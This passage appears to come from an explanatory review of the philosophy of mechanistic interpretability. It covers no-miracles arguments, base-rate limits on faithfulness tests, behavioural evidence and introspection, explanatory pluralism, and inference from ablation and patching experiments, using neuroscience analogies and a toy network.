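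Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers can find the ur-explanation by adapting the no-miracles argument for scientific realism. According to that argument, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first argue that a network's success on new data similarly suggests that its representations correspond to something real. They then argue that an explanation of a network is probably close to the ur-explanation if it predicts the values at every layer and interventions confirm that these values act as representations.

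Van Fraassen answered the original argument by saying that scientists discard unsuccessful theories, so it is no miracle that the surviving ones succeed. Training similarly discards weight settings that predict badly. This selection accounts well for a network's success on the training data, but less well for its success on new kinds of data.

The second application also depends on how many wrong explanations would pass the test. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidate explanations is right, that the right one always passes and that 5% of the wrong ones pass too. About 51 candidates then pass, so passing raises the probability that an explanation is right from 0.1% to only about 2%. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for one tiny network, which suggests that this is a practical concern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the statistical tests now in use may be much too weak to establish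 explanatory faithfulness.

They also claim that the ur-explanation is unique, but the argument does not establish this, because more than one explanation can be close to the truth. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that interpreting a network requires choosing a level of precision and a way to measure it, and that the best choice depends on the purpose.

### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

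In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches "at best, misleading". They accept that many algorithms can perform the same task, but argue that researchers need behaviour to decide what to explain, and usually find out what a component does by changing it and observing the outputs. They add that errors on unusual inputs can point to a particular algorithm.

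Research on whether language models can introspect shows how tests that record only outputs can provide evidence about a model's access to its own internal states. Early studies measured only whether models described themselves accurately, which a model might do by drawing on general knowledge about language models. A later study tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. If it can, that suggests it has access to information that its outputs do not convey to others.

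Some concepts, such as lying, nevertheless seem to require more than behaviour. On the usual philosophical definition, a speaker lies only if they say something they do not believe, so two systems could produce the same false sentence, one by mistake and the other as a lie. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Williams and colleagues report a proposal that an internal state should count as a belief only if the system uses the information the state carries. Researchers can test for this use by editing the state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

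Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that each network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating any one level as the real one. Similarly, researchers who split a network's internal vectors into features may find more or fewer depending on their settings, and there may be no correct number. Explanatory pluralism is the view that understanding a system often takes several models, each suited to a different purpose. On this view, a decomposition is good if it supports prediction and intervention.

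Pluralism allows explanations of f with different amounts of detail for different purposes. "Returns the larger number" is enough to predict its outputs on all inputs, while "starts with a" is needed to predict the effect of changing its neuron. Pluralism does not make "starts with b" an equally good explanation for someone who wants to edit that neuron, because it wrongly predicts what the edit will do.

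Schuster and Boge defend a strong form of pluralism, in which different kinds of explanation can be acceptable for the same phenomenon. They warn that explanations derived only from outputs may reflect correlations in the data or artefacts of the method. Since there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with, they recommend checking first whether each method gives consistent results in similar cases, and then whether different methods agree, though they note that all the methods may agree and still be wrong. Any method that depends only on the function gives the same result for f and g, so agreement among such methods provides no evidence about which mechanism a network uses.

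*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers must establish to infer a mechanism from observations. They must treat the choice of object, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis. They must then show that the network uses the information they found, work out what each component does with it, and determine how the components depend on one another. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across conditions or implementations, and return to earlier steps if necessary. At every step, the results depend partly on the method of measurement.

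Showing that a component matters does not show what it does. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The temporary effect therefore reflects disruption elsewhere in the brain as well as the region's own function. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components may partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input.

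For example, setting the neuron in f to 0 on (2, 5) lowers the output from 5 to 2, which shows that the neuron matters. This result fits two hypotheses: that the neuron carries the amount by which b exceeds a, and that it only signals that b is larger. Copying in the neuron's value from (1, 2), where b is also larger, distinguishes these hypotheses. If the neuron were only a signal, the output would stay at 5, but it becomes 3.

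To find out how components depend on one another, researchers may have to change several of them at once. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced a brain area in mice that were preparing a movement. The area's activity soon returned to the expected pattern when they silenced it on one side of the brain, but not when they silenced it on both. Each side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. An investigator who silenced only one side and recorded only the final movement might have concluded that the area was unnecessary.

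The last of these steps, searching for what stays the same, depends on which systems one compares. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm in a circuit can remain fairly stable across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. But by the factorisation argument, "start with a" can be an invariant only if the comparison leaves out g.
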